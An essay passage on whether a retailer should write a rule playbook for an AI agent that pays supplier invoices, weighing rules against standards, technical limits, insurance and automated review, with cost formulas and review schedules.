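Purchasing, the warehouse, finance and IT all have a stake in supplier payments. Without an agreed rule, such as "pay for what arrived", they may have to argue each time a supplier bills for 100 boxes and delivers 98. Hale, Borys and Adams observe in *Safety regulation* that the pressure for specific rules grows with the number of people who have to work together, and give the example of which side of the road to drive on. They wrote about government regulation for the Mercatus Center, which generally favours less of it, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for rules.

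The best argument against writing the rules down is that people who work together every day develop habits that work as well as rules and are easier to change. That is probably true of three people in one office, but it is less true once an agent does the work, because the agent never learned those habits.

Writing the rules down also settles who is responsible before anything goes wrong, when agreement is easier because nobody knows who would take the blame. Suppose a thief poses as a supplier and persuades a clerk to change the bank account on file, and the agent then pays eight invoices of $4,500, or $36,000 in total, into the thief's account. If nobody had decided who verifies new bank details, finance and purchasing each have a reason to say it was the other's job.

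But assigning a duty in writing can just mean choosing a scapegoat in advance. A playbook might make the clerk responsible for verifying new accounts without giving her time to phone anyone. People may also treat whatever the playbook omits as somebody else's problem. These are good reasons to give each duty to someone with the time and authority to carry it out, and to name one person to handle whatever the playbook omits, but they don't seem to justify leaving duties unassigned.

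Staff turnover is another reason to write the rules down. A clerk who has worked at a company for 15 years may know that one supplier sends a duplicate invoice every December. If she leaves without recording this, the company pays twice. Using an AI agent makes the problem worse over time, because fewer people handle ordinary invoices and learn such things.

A playbook records only what people can put into words, and it often leaves out why a rule exists. Someone who finds a $5,000 limit without an explanation can't tell whether someone set it in response to a fraud in 2024 or guessed. The retailer should add a one-sentence reason to each rule, which takes a minute and may save the next finance manager a week.

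### When does a rule beat judgement after the fact?

The legal scholar Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. For a rule, such as a speed limit, this is decided before people act, while for a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", a court decides afterwards whether the driver's speed was reasonable. A rule usually takes more work to create, but a standard takes more work each time someone has to apply it, so rules tend to be the better choice when similar cases come up often.

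A simple version of the comparison works for a company. Let F be the cost of writing the rule and n the number of decisions it covers before it goes out of date. Let j be the cost of judging one case on its merits, a the cost of applying the rule to one case, and m the average extra cost per case of the mistakes the rule causes because it fits some cases badly. Writing the rule is worthwhile when

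n × (j − a − m) > F.

Suppose four people each spend ten hours agreeing on the payment rule, a total of 2,400 minutes. Judging an invoice individually takes 10 minutes, and applying the rule takes one. The rule gives the wrong answer for 1% of invoices, and each error takes five hours to fix, which adds an average of 3 minutes per invoice. The rule saves 6 minutes per invoice overall, so it recovers the time spent agreeing on it after 400 invoices, or about 12 days. These figures are invented, but a real accounts department could get its own by timing its work.

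If the retailer makes a kind of payment only four times a year, such as a lawsuit settlement, the same rule would take a century to break even. The finance director should judge those payments as they arise. If the invoices varied so much that the rule was wrong for 3% of them, m would be 9 minutes and the rule would never break even, however many invoices it covered.

The formula also partly addresses the complaint that AI rules go out of date too quickly to be worth writing. If the payment rule lasted only four months, it would still cover 4,000 invoices, ten times the number needed to justify writing it. At a company with 50 invoices a month, it would cover only 200 in that time, and the company would do better with a shorter rule that one person can write in an afternoon.

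A capable agent can apply the standard "pay what we properly owe" to an invoice in seconds, which lowers j and makes standards more attractive. However, someone still has to find out whether the agent judged correctly, and by then the money may be in a thief's account. Standards work better for decisions the company can correct later, such as how to word a reminder to a supplier.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how complex either should be. "No payment above $5,000 without approval" is a simple rule, and a table with a different limit for each supplier is a complex one. The simple rule stops an obviously genuine $6,000 electricity bill and lets through a fake invoice for $4,900. The table would produce fewer such errors but take longer to write and maintain. A company whose playbook has become too long can therefore keep using rules and may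 only need to simplify them.

### The cases nobody foresaw

Rules cover the cases their writers thought of. The payment rule doesn't mention a supplier that goes bankrupt between delivery and payment, and paying the account on file could then be a mistake. Hale and colleagues explain why adding more detail doesn't solve this problem. They distinguish three kinds of rule, which for supplier payments might look like this:

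- A goal: "Lose less than 0.1% of supplier spending to wrong payments."
- A process rule: "Before adding a supplier, purchasing and finance assess the fraud risk and agree on a limit."
- An action rule: "Phone the supplier on the number already on file before changing its bank account."

The more closely a rule specifies an action, the more exceptions it has. For example, a rule to call a supplier on a particular number fails when the supplier moves and the number stops working. Goals and process rules have fewer exceptions, but they leave more for people to work out, so they require more competence and give less certainty. According to Hale and colleagues, small firms often prefer specific rules for this reason, while large firms with their own experts can use general ones.

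General rules can cover some situations their writers didn't foresee. In May 2026 IMDA applied the four broad dimensions of its existing framework to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. OpenClaw had launched with limited security controls. IMDA's advice includes keeping it away from financial transactions and using several agents with narrow roles instead of one with unrestricted access. IMDA didn't need a new framework to give this advice, whereas a list of approved products would not have helped.

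The retailer needs all three kinds of rule, plus one for invoices they don't cover. That rule can be a single line that requires the agent to hold the invoice and names the person the clerk should ask. It works only if the agent recognises that the other rules don't cover the invoice, which is another reason to put the main limits in the payment software.

### Should the people who follow the rules help to change them?

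*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviewed research on workplace safety rules and found two views of them. In the top-down view, experts write rules that limit what workers may do, and managers should suppress violations. In the bottom-up view, rules are routines that experienced workers build and adapt, because no document can cover the variety of real work.

A finance director with the top-down view would treat a clerk who pays suppliers without a delivery record as a problem, while one with the bottom-up view would ask why she did it. Perhaps the warehouse enters deliveries two days late and small suppliers can't wait for their money. In that case the company should fix the late entries rather than discipline the clerk, which would only teach her to hide what she does.

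Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, looked for such workarounds in a flight squadron of the Dutch air force. They asked 12 of its 55 members what made their jobs difficult and how they dealt with it, and collected 33 situations where goals conflicted. In 22 of them, people had developed an informal routine to cope. For example, requesting land for an exercise took a lot of paperwork and at least two weeks, so staff fitted the necessary information onto a single page, which the rules allowed.

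Twelve of the 22 routines broke a rule or guideline, and seven of those were invisible outside the squadron. The routines mostly helped people get more done. Four also reduced safety or security risks, while four others slightly increased them. The squadron had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units, so the air force as a whole learned very little from the good ideas or the bad ones.

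The study shows how a strict attitude to compliance can leave managers knowing less about the work, but it can't show how often rules get in the way. The researchers chose the squadron because they expected it to be good at finding workarounds, and they asked specifically about difficulties. They also scored the effects themselves from the interviews, and the lead researcher worked at air force headquarters.

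The strongest reply is that a company can't let everyone adapt the rules for payments. Thieves work by presenting a convincing reason for an exception, usually an urgent one. Rules that workers change locally are also hard for auditors to check and for new staff to learn. Hale and Borys try to keep the advantages of both views by making monitoring and revision central to managing rules. In their approach, the people who follow the rules regularly discuss them with their supervisors and, through the supervisors, with technical, safety and legal experts.

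For the retailer, this could mean allowing no exceptions to a few rules, such as the phone call before a change of bank account, and giving staff some freedom elsewhere. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues suggest that people who depart from a rule should do so openly and discuss it afterwards. A clerk might pay an invoice under $500 without a delivery record if she logs the reason, and her supervisor would review the reasons every week. If most of them were late warehouse entries, the company could work on getting deliveries recorded sooner.

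The agent should probably get top-down rules. According to Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues, even people who reject rigid rules for experts may accept that novices need them for a while, because novices haven't yet developed routines. An agent that starts each invoice with no memory of the last one never develops them. It shouldn't invent its own exceptions, but it can log every invoice the rule didn't fit, and the clerks can use that log when they revise the rule.

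### When the playbook is mainly for show

Companies sometimes write a playbook to show outsiders. A large customer asks to see the retailer's AI policy before signing a contract, so someone writes one, and nobody in accounts ever reads it. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) gives the standard explanation. It argues that organisations adopt many formal structures because society expects them, and that having these structures brings legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they improve the work.

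*Institutionalized Organizations* argues that because the expected structure may fit the work badly, organisations keep the structure in place while people do the work in their own way. This is known as decoupling. These organisations also reduce internal coordination and control to protect their legitimacy, meaning that managers avoid looking closely because they might not like what they find.

Suppose the playbook requires a supervisor to phone every supplier that changes its bank details. With 40 changes a month and 15 minutes per call, this takes ten hours a month, but nobody has given her time for it, so she ticks the box without phoning. The auditor confirms that every change has a tick, the customer receives a clean report, and the finance director has little reason to ask for the phone records. In IBM's figures, breached companies rarely had both an AI policy and regular audits for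 unapproved AI. This is consistent with companies writing rules without checking whether people follow them, though some may only have been short of staff.

One reply is that the display has value, since the retailer won the contract. A promise made for show can also become real when a new finance director, a regulator or an employee insists on it. A better reply is that unwritten rules can be just as hollow. "We always phone the supplier" may be only something people say around the office, and it is harder to disprove because nobody agreed what it meant. If the rule is written down, someone can check it by picking 20 changes of bank details and looking for 20 phone calls.

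If 12 of the calls are missing, the retailer should either give the supervisor the ten hours or write a rule she can follow. It could also make the tick harder to fake, for example by having the payment software block payments to a new account until the supervisor enters a code that only the supplier can give her over the phone.

### Slow approval for careful teams

Approval rules mostly burden the people who obey them. Suppose 25 teams each want to use an agent, and five of the teams are careless. The 20 careful teams register their agents and wait six weeks for approval. Only one careless team registers, and the other four start using their agents immediately. The company has delayed its careful teams by a combined 120 weeks and reviewed only one of the five agents that most needed it. Its register would also understate the risk, because it omits the other four.

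The delays tend to grow because people who write rules have more reason to add them than to remove them. Hale and colleagues point out that regulators are more likely to be blamed for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily. A compliance department is in much the same position, since it can easily add a rule after an incident and is rarely thanked for removing one.

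But a written rule can also give permission. A rule such as "Any team may use an agent that only reads invoices, once it has made a one-line entry in the register" saves time, because without it a careful employee would ask somebody and wait for an answer. Registration should also give the team something it wants, such as the agent's login to the invoice system. A careless team would then have to register to get anything done, unless it pasted invoices into a private account. This objection is therefore a strong argument against slow approval but only a weak one against writing rules down.

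### What could a company rely on instead?

The most serious alternative to a playbook is technical limits with no manual. Software limits still need a specification, since someone has to set a limit of, say, $5,000 and decide whether it applies to each invoice or to each supplier per day. If the settings are readable and have a change history, they could serve as the rules. They would always match what the agent can do, which no separate document can guarantee. Bain considers automated controls the most effective kind, although it recommends policies and a council alongside them.

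A small company with one agent may need no playbook beyond a settings file with comments. In a larger company, the settings don't cover what a clerk should do with a blocked invoice or who may raise the limit. Engineers could add those rules as comments, but the comments would then amount to a playbook, and the finance department might never see it.

Trained judgement can work remarkably well. Aircraft carrier crews have a very good safety record, though they have written down little of their daily procedure. But they practise constantly and learn from experienced colleagues on the job. A clerk who handles a few odd invoices a week gets much less practice, and training her doesn't improve the AI agent. Bain mentions an unnamed online bank that sharply reduced improper customer messages after short training sessions, but it gives no figures, and the bank also handed out one-page cheat sheets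 of written rules.

The retailer could also leave the problem to liability and insurance. If its vendor had to cover wrong payments, the vendor would have a strong reason to prevent them. Liability is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because a court or an arbitrator decides afterwards whether everyone took reasonable care. It suits rare, large losses better than frequent small ones, which would cost more to dispute than to absorb. An insurer might cover the $36,000 theft above a deductible, but it would probably want to know how the retailer verifies bank details. Hale and colleagues count insurers among the bodies that issue their own rules, so a company that relies on insurance may end up following its insurer's playbook.

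Automated review has a similar limitation. A second model could check every payment before it goes out, and Anthropic's experiment with coding commands suggests it might catch far more than a tired supervisor would. But the model needs criteria. If its only instruction is to "flag anything unusual", it may stop a payment to a genuine new supplier and pass a fraud that looks routine. Once finance writes better criteria, those are rules that someone has to approve and keep current.

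So the alternatives mostly reduce how much a company has to write. For the retailer's ordinary invoices, the best mix is probably strict limits in the software, an automated check for fraud and a page or two of written rules for the clerks. Insurance can cover the rare large loss that these measures fail to prevent.

### How often should the rules change?

Singapore's framework shows how quickly such documents can become outdated. IMDA revised it within four months, adding system complexity and the use of outside vendors' agents as risk factors, and advice to monitor override rates and response times. A company that copied the January version into its playbook would have lacked this check on its approvers.

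The broad structure held up much better. The four dimensions remain, and most of the listed changes concern risk factors, controls and case studies. Zheng and colleagues aimed for the same kind of stability at ExxonMobil by defining autonomy levels by observable behaviour and decision-making authority, without reference to particular models or benchmarks. A rule that lets any agent with 600 clean audits pay invoices can last for years, because it doesn't expire with the next model release as a rule naming a specific model would.

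The parts of a playbook therefore need different schedules. For supplier payments, a reasonable one might be:

| Part of the playbook | Example | Regular review | Reopen at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | Finance answers for supplier payments | Every year | The responsible person leaves or the departments reorganise |
| Procedures | How to verify a new bank account | Every six months | A fraud succeeds, or a spot check finds missing phone calls |
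| Limits and permissions | $5,000 per invoice, and the list of tools | Every four months | The agent gets a new model or tool, or the rule is wrong for 3% of invoices |

The 3% is the point at which the rule stopped saving time in the earlier example. A trigger should be something that somebody will notice. "When the technology changes significantly" is a poor trigger because nothing alerts anyone when that happens. The retailer may not know that its vendor has replaced the model, so the contract should require the vendor to give notice.

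The regular interval depends on how much the triggers miss. Suppose each review costs C, k relevant changes a year escape the triggers, and each one costs the company D per year until a review catches it. With reviews T years apart, a change goes unnoticed for T/2 years on average, so the yearly cost is C/T + k × D × T/2. This is lowest when

T = √(2C ÷ (k × D)).

If a review costs $2,000, the triggers miss four changes a year and each missed change costs $10,000 a year, the best interval is just under four months. If better triggers caught three of those four changes, the interval would double to about seven and a half months. The dollar figures are guesses, but the interval depends on the square root of the costs, so a company that isn't sure whether a stale rule costs it $10,000 or $20,000 a year will still get roughly the right interval.

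The formula also leaves out the harm that frequent revision can do to compliance. Hale and colleagues cite evidence that firms are less likely to comply with a rule if they expect it to change, and clerks may well behave the same way. The retailer should make immediate changes only when there is real danger and leave minor ones for the scheduled review.

Reviews also need a step for scrapping rules. The cycle that Hale and colleagues describe starts with watching how people use a rule and evaluating whether it works. Managers then enforce, redesign or scrap it. Many companies probably enforce rules without scrapping any. One remedy is to make every rule expire unless its owner can point to a case in the past year where it mattered. Rules against rare disasters would need an exception, because they may look useless for a decade.

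The agent's permission to pay should also expire if nobody reviews it, but with a month's notice, so that someone can audit a sample of its payments before the finance director decides whether to renew it. If the permission lapsed overnight, the clerks would have to judge 1,000 invoices a month at 10 minutes each, about 167 hours of work, and the director would renew it immediately without a review.
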